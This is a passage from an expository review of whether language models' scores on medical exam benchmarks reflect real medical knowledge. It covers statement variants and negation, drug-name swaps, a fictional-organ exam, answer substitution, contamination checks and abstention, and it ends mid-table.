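| Inversion | Hypertension may be treated by moexipril. | True |
| Instantiation | If a patient takes moexipril, he/she can treat hypertension. | True |
| Inversion and instantiation | If a patient suffers from hypertension, he/she should take moexipril. | True |
| Negation | Moexipril is not able to treat hypertension. | False |
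| Inversion and negation | Hypertension cannot be treated by moexipril. | False |
| Instantiation and negation | Taking moexipril has no effect on treating hypertension. | False |
| All three | A patient that suffers from hypertension has no need to take moexipril. | False |

Zhou and colleagues wrote templates for the statements in discussion with clinicians. Llama3-70B then reworded each statement without changing its basic structure. Llama3-70B was also one of the models tested, so they repeated the experiment with a different model doing the rewording. Llama3-70B's score barely changed (76.9% and 77.4%). They also built eight statements from each of their randomly swapped false triples, with the answers reversed.

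Some of the variants don't follow from the original fact. Many drugs treat hypertension, and moexipril is unsafe in pregnancy, so a careful doctor could reject the claim that a patient with hypertension "should take" it. The doctor could also accept that a patient whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug doesn't need moexipril, and the test would mark both answers wrong.

A worse problem is that the templates for genes can produce false statements that the key lists as true. With the example from MKJ, one template would produce "If a patient suffers from Noonan syndrome, then he/she has lesions in SOS1 gene", but mutations in SOS1 cause only a minority of cases. Three doctors compared the statements for 50 facts with the original triples and rated their reliability highly, so the problem may be confined to certain relations, but a faulty template affects every fact that uses it.

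### Average and joint accuracy

Zhou and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Let s_ij be 1 if the model judges statement *i* about fact *j* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with *m* statements for each of *n* facts:

average accuracy = (1/nm) Σ_j Σ_i s_ij

joint accuracy = (1/n) Σ_j Π_i s_ij

Average accuracy is the share of all statements that the model judges correctly. Joint accuracy is the share of facts for which it judges every statement correctly. A program that always answers "false" has an average accuracy of 50% and a joint accuracy of zero. Tossing a coin for each statement gives an expected joint accuracy of 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

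All twelve models that Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. On MedLAMA, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 85.8% when each fact appeared in a single template and 81.7% across the eight variants. Llama3-70B fell from 86.6% to 76.9%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 82.1% to 66.2%. The first two models were practically level on the single template, so a test with one statement per fact would have missed the difference between them. (GPT-4o's scores come from only 200 triples, to save money.)

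An average of 81.7% is compatible with very different amounts of knowledge. If GPT-4o's errors were independent and each statement had an 81.7% chance of a correct answer, it would judge all eight correctly for 0.817⁸, or 20%, of the facts. It would then have learned something about most of the facts but often make errors because of the wording. If its errors all fell on the same facts, its joint accuracy would be 81.7%, and it would lack the other facts entirely, however they were worded. Joint accuracy could even be zero, since the model makes about 1.5 errors per fact, enough for at least one error on every fact if they are spread evenly.

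Zhou and colleagues found that joint accuracy declined as they raised the number of statements per fact from one to eight. It declined more slowly when they used eight statements that Llama3-70B had written freely from the triple, most of which changed the words but kept the structure. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B declined more slowly than the other models, partly because a model that makes fewer errors on individual statements will have fewer facts with at least one error.

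*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports joint scores for more recent models on exam questions. It puts about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a third collection into seven formats: the original, an open question without options, and five that change the options, for example by labelling them with Roman numerals or by asking for the three wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy in its hardest format | Accuracy in its easiest format | Right in all seven | Same answer in all seven |
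|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64.1% | 90.6% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.5% | 87.1% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 89.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.9% | 69.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

If GPT-5-mini's errors had been independent across the seven formats, its joint accuracy would have been about 29%, the product of its seven accuracies. It was actually 58%, close to the ceiling of 64% set by its hardest format. Its errors were therefore heavily clustered on the same facts, and most of the gap between 90.6% and 58% came from one difficult format. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, has a joint score near zero for the same reason. Joint scores depend so much on the hardest format that they can't be compared between tests that use different formats.

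Each of these questions also requires more than one fact. A language model matched the open answers to the original options, and people who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5% of them.

### Whether "not" tests medicine or language

Half of PretexEval's statements contain a negation. A model that handles "not" badly will fail them even if it has every fact, so a low joint accuracy could reflect poor reading instead of missing medical knowledge.

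Zhou and colleagues measured average accuracy as they added one operation at a time, so the two kinds of statement can be separated. The table compares the original and inverted statements on MedLAMA with the negated versions of both. The last column is a new calculation from the published averages and assumes that each kind of statement counts equally.

| Model | Statements without "not" | Statements with "not" |
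|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | 80.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.8% | 44.6% |

Vicuna-7B scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the negated statements, although they concern the same facts. It would have scored about 28% if it had ignored every "not", so it probably ignored many of them. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain this well, because the testers first showed each model five solved examples of the same kind of statement. The objection is therefore largely right for the weaker models, and their joint accuracy understates their knowledge of medical facts.

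It hardly applies to GPT-4o, whose score fell only about one point with negation. By the same calculation, GPT-4o scored about 80% on the four statements about a patient, which include the debatable claims about what a patient "should take". That is slightly lower than its score on the negated statements. The difference could be chance, since there were only 200 triples, but some of GPT-4o's decline may come from loose logic in the test itself.

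Language models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on negated versions of questions they had answered correctly, covering various subjects. For example, a model might still answer "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of France. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

*CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tested models that read chest X-rays. On one set of questions with negated findings, accuracy ranged from 0.39% to 67.06% across models. On another set, a rule that corrected only reversed answers raised accuracy from 29.55% to 79.29%. A large share of those errors came from confusing "no X" with "X", which is a serious fault in a clinical tool but is different from lacking medical knowledge.

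Testers can require opposite answers without using "not" by pairing a true statement with one that has a wrong object. MKJ already pairs each true statement with three false ones. A fact could count as known only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects all three false ones. Flipping a coin for each answer would pass this test 6.25% of the time, and always answering "false" would never pass. The false statements would have to be plausible and actually false, which swapping objects at random doesn't guarantee.

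### Different tasks on the same fact

A model may also have learned to answer one type of question particularly well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MultifacetEval*, an earlier test from the same group, therefore ask about each fact in four types of question:

- A multiple-choice question asks for the best of several options.
- A revision question shows someone's answer to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to confirm or correct it.
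- A multiple-answer question asks for every option that fits, without saying how many there are.
- A true-or-false question gives a single statement and no options.

The questions are based on DiseK, a database of the symptoms, affected sites, drugs and operations for 1,000 common diseases, which 20 medical experts annotated over about three months. Each question also has a negated version, giving ten questions per fact. A model has "mastered" a fact only if it answers all ten correctly. A second set adapts 800 questions from MedQA in a similar way.

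Revision questions show how easily a habit can pass for knowledge. Half of them supply the correct answer, so a model that always agrees with what it sees gets half of them right. Zhou and colleagues noticed that some models did this and changed the scoring to

score = (1/N) × accuracy when the supplied answer is right + ((N − 1)/N) × accuracy when it is wrong

where N is the number of options. With four options, a model that always agrees now scores 25%, the same as blind guessing on a multiple-choice question.

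Thirteen models from 2024 or earlier did better on multiple-choice questions than on the other three types, and the share of facts they mastered was far below their exam scores. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the finding consistent with a patient's disease, but answered "false" when the testers presented the same finding as a statement.

That contradiction is good evidence of fragile knowledge, because both questions test the same fact. Failures on multiple-answer questions are harder to interpret, because a model has to judge every option correctly and each option tests a separate fact. A model might know that fever is a symptom of a disease and still lose the point because it was wrong about whether a rash is. Some of the gap between exam scores and "mastery" therefore comes from testing more facts.

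### Swapping brand and generic drug names

Exam questions mostly use generic drug names such as ibuprofen, while patients often use brand names such as Advil. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions in which the swap created an error or an ambiguity, leaving 726. The swap did not change the correct answers to these questions.

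Swapping brand and generic drug names in the questions lowered accuracy by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, while models available only through a company's service generally lost less. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time. They could match the names but didn't always do so when answering another question.

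Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions and did worse when an unfamiliar name changed the wording. They found that 99% of MedQA's test questions, but only 34% of MedMCQA's, shared a run of words with Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Yet the swap lowered scores more on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if memorised wording were the main cause. OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma, lost three points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA, although its MedQA score was only 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

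Another possible explanation is that replacing a generic name with a brand name removes a clue. Generic names have standard endings that indicate the type of drug. Moexipril, for example, belongs to the "-pril" drugs, which lower blood pressure, but its brand name, Univasc, has no such ending.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how much models rely on these endings. They invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and asked models what each drug was. The models often chose the definition that matched the ending, even though one option said that the drug did not exist.

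For 653 real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning of the name, the ending or both with invented syllables, and recorded the probability that a model gave to the right definition. They then calculated

ending score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither)

where the subscripts show which part of the real name remained. If the probability is 0.9 for the full name, 0.7 with only the real ending and 0.2 with neither part, the ending accounts for 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of what the model gets from the name. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and mainly on the whole name for 157. For another 250, the real name gave no reliable advantage over an invented one.

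Mo and colleagues didn't test brand names, so the loss of the generic name's ending is only a plausible cause of the drop. Brand names are also rarer in training text, which could also explain the drop. In either case, a model that answers correctly only with the generic name may know about the drug's class without knowing much about the drug itself.

### Facts a model has but does not state

The brand-name experiment suggests that a model can answer wrongly even when it has learned the relevant fact. Kimi K2.5's higher exam score when it reasoned in writing first suggests the same.

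A more direct approach compares the probabilities inside a model with the answer it writes. Mo and colleagues did this for the real drugs in their multiple-choice test. Averaged over all 653 drugs, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right definition the highest probability 65% of the time, but its written answer was right only 54% of the time. The figures were 50% and 43% for OLMo-3-7B, and 72% and 63% for Meditron3-7B, a medical version of Qwen. Counting only written answers would miss some of the right definitions these models could pick out.

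This gap is weak evidence of hidden medical knowledge. The probabilities come from ten versions of each question with different option orders, so they are not directly comparable with the written answers. The gap was also about as large for drugs that Qwen identified mainly by their endings (93% and 80%) as for those it identified by the whole name (93% and 79%), so part of what it failed to write was inferred from spelling. When Mo and colleagues asked in an open question whether a drug suited a condition, the gap sometimes reversed. Among the drugs whose names gave Qwen no reliable signal, its written answers treated 62% as real, while its probabilities favoured "yes" for only 42%.

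Ranking the right option first is easier than producing the fact unprompted. A fact that never appears in the written answer doesn't help users. Whether the model lacks a fact or only fails to state it matters more to developers, because better prompts or training might bring out a fact the model already has, while a missing fact has to come from another source.

### Consistent answers that are wrong or poorly founded

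A model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it in every form of the question. In the results from Cocchieri and colleagues, a rough measure of this is the share of questions a model answered the same way in all seven formats minus the share it answered correctly in all seven. GPT-5-mini gave the same wrong answer in all seven on about 5% of the questions, which is around half of all its errors in its easiest format. About one in 13 of the answers it never changed was wrong, compared with one in nine for GPT-OSS-120B.

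Some of these may be faults in the answer key, as with the questions that all twelve models missed in the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal. The proportion also depends on the formats. One format replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options", which is more likely to disturb a right answer than a wrong one, because the wrong option is still listed. Even so, a doctor who trusted GPT-5-mini whenever it stayed consistent would have encountered a fair number of errors.

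A consistent answer can also be right for a bad reason. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one of these concepts from the question and asked again. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the concept had not driven it.

Only 23% of the removals changed the answer (21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong). Models that gave the same answer more often over ten runs were less affected by the removals, with a correlation of −0.47. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models may reach right answers by stable shortcuts and then justify those answers with plausible medical language.

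A sound diagnosis would produce much the same pattern. When a case contains five clues pointing to one disease, a good doctor will keep the diagnosis after losing any one of them. Easy cases tend to have more such clues, so answers to them would be right, consistent and hard to change. By contrast, a model that answers inconsistently may change its answer on a second attempt even when no clue has been removed.

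One of the paper's examples suggests this happened. GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as a reason for its answer about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. The syndrome was the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as printed, so removing it should have changed nothing. But the answer changed, and the study counted the syndrome as a genuine cause. Removing details the model had not cited would show how often answers change anyway.

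Bolla and colleagues also found that two models, MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B, gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. The low overlap may reflect differences in phrasing rather than in reasons, since MedGemma's own lists overlapped by only 7% from one run to the next. These results are better evidence that a model's list of reasons is unstable than that its answers rest on shortcuts.

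The study's rewording results are easier to interpret. MedGemma kept its answer in 90% of rewordings, but OpenBioLLM-8B did so in only 49%. An answer that changes about half the time when the clinical details stay the same can't be counted as knowledge.

A model can also judge a single statement correctly for the wrong reason. It could judge all eight statements about moexipril correctly only because the drug's name ends in "-pril". It might then do equally well on eight statements about "dimipril", a drug that does not exist.

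## Correct answers without the medical fact

An invented drug such as "dimipril" is a useful control because no model can have learned a fact about something that doesn't exist. If a model still beats chance on questions about it, the points above chance must come from cues in the questions or from general reasoning. Griot and colleagues wrote a whole exam about a fictional organ, the Glianorex.

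### An exam about an organ that does not exist

A physician wrote a short description of the Glianorex, including its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model then used its own textbook to write four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 488 in all, and translated them into French. The researchers shuffled the options so that the right answer could not be guessed from its position.

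Fourteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had completed part of the licensing exam within the previous five years tried 100 of the English questions. Each scored 27%, about what blind guessing would give. They rated the quality of the questions about 6.9 out of 7, but said they had to guess because so much depended on invented terms.

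Griot and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-V3 the exam with and without the questions. It scored 70.1% on the full exam and 46.5% when it saw only the four options for each question, where chance is 25%. The options alone therefore accounted for 21.5 of the 45.1 percentage points by which the model beat chance on the full exam. The model wasn't picking the longest answer, since the options it chose were not longer on average than the others.

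Its written reasoning suggests that it relied instead on made-up facts, real medicine and exam technique. The made-up facts, such as the claim that "Glianorex Imagery Sonography" is the most specific test for a disease called autoimmune Glianorexiditis, usually led to a wrong answer. Reasoning from real medicine occasionally led to a correct inference but often to a mistake, as when it applied the genetic risk factors for known autoimmune diseases to Glianorexiditis. Its exam technique included choosing a detailed option over vague ones and, once, choosing option D for "resembling how hypothetical disorders are framed in exams."

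Griot and colleagues read only a subset of the answers and don't report how common each strategy was. Asking for written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the model could find most of the right answers without writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning shows which cues were available to the model, but it is weaker evidence of which ones the model used.

### What the correction for guessing makes of these scores

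The usual correction for guessing, applied to the average of 63.8%, implies that the models knew 52% of the answers, although there was nothing to know. It would also imply that DeepSeek-V3 knew 29% of the answers to questions it had not seen.

The error comes from assuming that one in four guesses is correct. If guesses succeed at a rate g and the score is p, the share of answers known is (p − g)/(1 − g). The table shows this share for three possible exam scores, using the rate for blind guessing and the two rates from the Glianorex study.

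| Exam score | Share known if g is 25% | Share known if g is 46.5% | Share known if g is 63.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 44% | 17% |
| 80% | 73% | 63% | 45% |
| 95% | 93% | 91% | 86% |

For a model that scores 70%, the assumed guessing rate determines whether it seems to know most of the answers or very few. For a model that scores 95%, the three estimates are close together because guessing can explain few of its answers. The best current models score above 95% on MedQA, so cues as strong as those in the Glianorex exam would still leave most of their correct answers unexplained. However, newer models may guess better than those of 2024, and nobody has published their scores on a similar exam.

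Some Glianorex questions probably gave the answer away while others gave no help, and the 63.8% average doesn't show how many there were of each kind. Subtracting the blind guessing rate removes only the least luck a tester could reasonably expect.

### Whether the result carries over to real exams

The Glianorex exam may contain more cues to the right answer than a real exam because language models wrote it. A model that turns a textbook passage into a question tends to put the passage's specific wording into the right option and has to make up the wrong ones. Other models, trained on similar text, could detect the difference even if a human reader could not. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions to guard against the quirks of either, but this doesn't remove patterns that both share. Questions written by people about the same organ would be a better test.

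Options-only tests on other exams suggest that cues are common, though not always as strong. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models that saw only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. Memorisation and a bias toward certain answers did not fully explain this. The models also compared the options with each other and sometimes inferred the missing question.

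The comparison included only two physicians. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 27% is about nine points either way, so their results are clearly below the models' average and consistent with guessing. This shows that physicians wouldn't know the answers from ordinary medical training. It's poor evidence that people can't use the same cues as the models, because the physicians had no particular reason to try. A student with years of practice in exam technique might have done better.

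Although the models didn't have the fact being tested, some of their success could also come from legitimate inference. A doctor who reads about an unfamiliar disease ending in "-itis" will reasonably expect inflammation. The options-only score can't reflect clinical reasoning about the patient or the question, because the model sees neither. Performance on the options alone accounts for about half of DeepSeek-V3's advantage over chance. The other half required the question and may include sensible reasoning as well as word matching.

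Griot and colleagues found that models with higher MedQA scores also did better on the English version of the Glianorex exam, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation. They suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical exams. The correlation could also arise simply because larger and better-trained models tend to do well on most tests, whether or not those tests share cues.

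Their stronger evidence comes from two small medical models, both made by giving the general-purpose model Mistral-7B extra training that included medical multiple-choice questions. Meerkat-7B's extra training consisted only of such questions. Both models beat Mistral-7B on the English Glianorex questions, although no training could have taught them about the organ. The advantage disappeared in French. Practice had apparently improved their exam technique in the language of the practice questions.

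### Polish exams with fewer cues

Another way to measure the effect of cues is to remove them from real questions and see how far scores fall. Lasik and colleagues did this with 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some of them also in English. The original questions have five options each. About two-thirds could take one of four changes:

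- Some questions list several statements and offer combinations such as "1, 2" or "3 only" as options. The new version drops the combinations and asks for every true statement.
- Others include options such as "answers A and B are correct". The new version removes these and asks for every right option.
- In answer substitution, "none of the answers is correct" replaces the right option and becomes the right answer.
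- Questions that make sense without options become open-ended.

They tested 21 open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the English exams and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. These figures combine the first three changes and leave out the open-ended questions. The table shows each change separately for the same model, with its published scores averaged over the seven sets of exams.

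| Change | Original questions | Changed questions | Expected score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 73.5% | 48.5% | 20%, then 14% with three statements or 3% with five |
| Name every right option | 76.2% | 48.2% | 20%, then 14% with three options or 3% with five |
| Answer substitution | 79.8% | 46.0% | 20% both times |

Two of the changes make blind guessing harder, because an answer counts only if it matches the whole set. The correction for guessing puts an upper limit on this effect. If the model either knew the complete answer or guessed blindly among the five options, it knew 67% of the original statement questions and would still have scored 67% on the new version if every guess had failed. The lower chance level can therefore explain at most about 7 of the 25 points lost on these questions and, by the same reasoning, at most about 6 of the 28 lost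 on the questions about right options.

Most of the remaining loss probably comes from partial knowledge, which helps more when the model is given options. One question lists three statements about complications of chemotherapy, of which the first two are true. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A model that knows only that the third statement is false can rule out three options. The other two both include the second statement, so the model only has to guess whether the first is true, and it has an even chance of being right. In the new version, it has to judge both the first and second statements.

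Exact matching is also strict because one wrong judgment fails the whole question. If a question has four statements and a model judges each correctly 84% of the time, independently, it will get all four right only half the time. Qwen3.5-122B could therefore have scored 48.5% while knowing most of the individual statements. Scoring each statement separately would have shown whether it knew them. The published results don't show whether a model lost useful cues or had to know more facts to earn the same point.

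Answer substitution avoids this problem because five options remain and only one is right. It also produced the largest fall in scores. But it has a different fault, since a program that always chose "none of the answers is correct" would score 100%. After the substitution, the small medical model MediPhi rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish final exam for medical graduates, but fell from 63% to 20% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues attribute the rise to a habit of choosing that option in Polish.

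The response format may have made the drops in score larger. For most of the changed questions, models could output only option letters or statement numbers, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first. Small details of the prompt that had nothing to do with medicine also had large effects. The prompt in an earlier version of the benchmark included a sample reply that gave B as the correct answer, and models then leaned towards B. Meditron3-70B averaged 16.8% with that prompt and 55.8% after Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted the output. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show how far their scores would fall.

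### Grading the open-ended answers

Without answer options, a model has almost no cues, and random guesses are almost never correct. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, so by this measure it could produce well over half of the answers without seeing options. It averaged 75.1% on all the original questions, but the two sets of questions are different.

That figure depends on another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which compared each answer with the official one. Six medical experts checked a sample of these comparisons. Their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which corresponds to disagreement on about 15% of the answers. The experts' agreement with each other was much higher, at 0.921, after the researchers removed one who differed from the rest.

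The automated grader tended to accept an answer that contained the expected information even if the model had added something false, and it usually overlooked medical terms that don't exist. When a model gave a good answer to a different reading of the question, the experts accepted it but the grader tended to reject it. The experts marked only smaller models' answers, so the grader's accuracy on Qwen3.5-122B's answers is unknown.

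The experts excluded 167 of the 1,200 samples because the question was unclear or invalid. If the full set has a similar share of such questions, even an excellent doctor would score well below 100%.

### Replacing the right answer

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed answer substitution, in which "none of the other answers" replaces the correct option, as a general test for memorisation. A model that has learned to associate a question with the words of its answer can no longer use that association to choose an option. It has to reject each of the other options, and it may also have learned that "none" is seldom correct in exams.

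Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a short study in JAMA Network Open. They made the substitution in 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician checked each one and confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now correct in 68. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

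| Model | Original questions | After substitution | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. They interpret the drops in score as a sign of pattern matching. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. All six models are now old, and the samples were small. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a published margin of error of about 3 to 19 points.

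About a third of the questions failed the clinician's check. This is unsurprising because the exam often asks for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "most appropriate" next step, and removing the best answer from such a question can make the second-best a reasonable choice. Lasik and colleagues selected questions for substitution with a program that searches for set phrases, and they describe no clinical check of the results. Some of the 34 points that Qwen3.5-122B lost may therefore come from questions where another option had become defensible.

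### Whether "none of the above" is simply harder

People also do worse when the right answer is "none of the above". *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, concludes that such questions are harder than ordinary ones with the same content, which agrees with nearly all published experiments. In one of those experiments, cited in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), students' average score fell from 61% to 42%.

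Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, gave 128 university students one of three versions of a 30-question test of political knowledge. Students got 75% right with ordinary options, and 49% when "none of the above" was the right answer to 20 of the questions. This 26-point gap is about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop, yet few people would conclude that the students had only been matching patterns. The test was not medical, and the students took it online without supervision, but the comparison undermines the claim that anyone who reasons should score the same on both versions.

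Klapproth suggests that removing the right answer turns recognition into recall. Someone who half remembers a name can pick it from a list, but if the name isn't there, they have to remember it well enough to know that it is missing. This explanation also fits the models, since DeepSeek-R1 usually works towards an answer before it chooses an option and so has something to compare with the list. But the explanation reveals a gap in the argument of Sánchez Salido and colleagues, because a model that has memorised the right answer and can recall it would also detect that it is missing.

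The human results can't simply be subtracted from the models' drops in score, however, because people seem to choose "none of the above" too often and models too rarely. In a third version of Klapproth's test, "none of the above" was wrong for 20 of the 30 questions. Students scored only 44%, and more than half of their wrong answers were "none of the above". When Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, adding "none of the above" as a wrong option hardly changed the scores, but making it the right answer cut them by 30% to 50%.

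This reluctance is partly a response bias that training can change. Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions with "none of the above" as an option. With one training method, its score on substituted questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, which gives no evidence that the model had gained medical knowledge. Some of the gain came from choosing "none" more often, since its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none" was a wrong option.

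The option's wording also affects scores. The same small Llama model scored 32% on substituted questions when the option read "None of the above" and 13% when it read "Answer not found".

A fall in accuracy after answer substitution is therefore evidence that a model depended on seeing the right answer, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much medical knowledge the model lacks. A better test would ask about each fact twice, with "none" as the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other. It would count the fact only if the model got both right, so that a habit of choosing or avoiding "none" would earn no credit.

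### How researchers look for contamination

A model may also answer correctly because its training data contained the question. Searching that data is the direct way to check, but most developers don't publish it, so researchers rely on indirect signs.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that answer substitution reduced accuracy by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU, which is public, and by 50% on Spanish university entrance questions that had never been online. They interpret the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination, but the two sets also differ in subject and level, which could explain a gap of this size.

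They also report that scores fell further in a question's original language than in translation, as would be expected if models had memorised the original wording. But their published scores don't show this. On MMLU, which was originally in English, scores fell by an average of 57% in English and 58% in Spanish. On the entrance questions, which were originally in Spanish, they fell by about 50% in both languages.

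Lasik and colleagues looked for contamination in three ways. One was a quiz in which six models had to pick an original exam question from among reworded copies. A model that has seen the question before should pick it more often than chance. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated contamination was about 9% for exams from 2015 and 10% for exams from spring 2026, which were too recent to have been in its training data. The 10% must therefore reflect false positives, so the 9% is not evidence of contamination. Results for the other five models were similarly flat or irregular across the years.

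They also searched the web for questions from the 2023 final exam for medical graduates. Of the 194 pages they retrieved, 169 contained the question, but only 36 contained the right answer, because many were previews of paid study sites. For the specialist exam that Polish doctors take later, they found no page with both a question and its answer. They checked only the top result for each question, so answers could be available elsewhere, including behind the paywalls. Scores on the English versions were not consistently lower for the newest exams.

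If memorised answers explained the effect of substitution, scores should fall more on the graduates' exam, whose answers are easier to find, than on the specialist exam. Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 35 points on both, from 88% to 53% on the graduates' exam and from 74% to 39% on the specialist exam. Contamination may well have raised some individual scores, but it doesn't look like the main reason for the falls.

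### Why a memorised item is not a known fact

Having seen a question in training is not a problem if the model can still use the fact when the wording changes. A model that learned about direct inguinal hernias from a practice question should also be able to identify one in a differently worded case, or explain where it emerges. If it answers correctly only with the original wording, it has memorised the question without learning the fact.

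Faulty questions offer an unusual way to detect memorised items. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, examined the 63 of 1,273 MedQA test questions that OpenAI's o1 had answered wrongly. They traced each question to the study website it came from. MedQA had left out a figure needed to answer 14 of them, such as a graph of pressure and volume in the heart that was needed for a diagnosis. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. So 26 of the 63 apparent errors, or 41%, were due to faults in the benchmark.

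These 26 questions make up 2% of the test, which mattered little when models scored 60% but matters now that the best models make few errors. The best score in the comparison by Freyer and colleagues, 96.9%, leaves about 40 wrong answers. If that model missed the same 26 questions, they would account for most of its errors. The test probably contains more faulty questions, because Liu and colleagues checked only those that o1 got wrong.

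The models rarely reported a problem. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini reported a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reported five missing figures and one ambiguity.

Liu and colleagues' method could also be used to test for contamination, though they did not use it that way. One of the ambiguous questions describes a 78-year-old woman with dementia and bacteria in her urine, whose daughter says that she has trouble finding things. In MedQA's wording, her confusion could be a new symptom of infection, which would call for an antibiotic. The keyed answer is that she needs no treatment, and the corrected version makes clear that the confusion is part of her dementia. A model that reasons from the MedQA wording can easily miss the keyed answer, so if a model chose the keyed answer on many such questions, memorisation would be a likely reason. o1's errors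 on these 26 questions suggest that it had not memorised them.

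## Whether models recognise what they do not know

GPT-5.2 reported a fault in only six of the 26 defective MedQA questions. A model that noticed such faults, or gaps in its own knowledge, could abstain. In a clinic, abstaining would prompt a doctor to look for the answer elsewhere. It would also make the model's remaining answers on a test better evidence of knowledge, because fewer of them would be lucky guesses.

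### What abstaining gains and costs

Two numbers describe a model that can abstain:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

accuracy on answered questions = right answers / questions answered

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It knows 60 of the answers and would guess blindly on the other 40. The table shows the average results of different ways of abstaining.

| Questions the model declines | Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy on answered questions | Share of right answers that it knew |
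|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70 | 70% | 86% |
| 30 at random | 70% | 49 | 70% | 86% |
| 30 that it would guess | 70% | 62.5 | 89% | 96% |
| 38 that it would guess and 22 that it knows | 40% | 38.5 | 96% | 99% |

Abstaining on guesses raises accuracy and makes each right answer stronger evidence of knowledge, while abstaining at random does neither. The model in the last row is the most accurate, but it withholds 22 answers that it knows. Accuracy on answered questions therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers.

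A tester can set a confidence threshold and treat every answer below it as an abstention, even if the model never says "I don't know". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this with PubMedQA and a set of scientific claims. The models had similar accuracy when they had to answer everything, but removing the least confident answers sharply reduced their error rates.

Thresholds can also mislead. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. The table gives the results on MetaMedQA, an exam described below.

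| Answers accepted | Jev: coverage, accuracy | GPT-6 Sol: coverage, accuracy |
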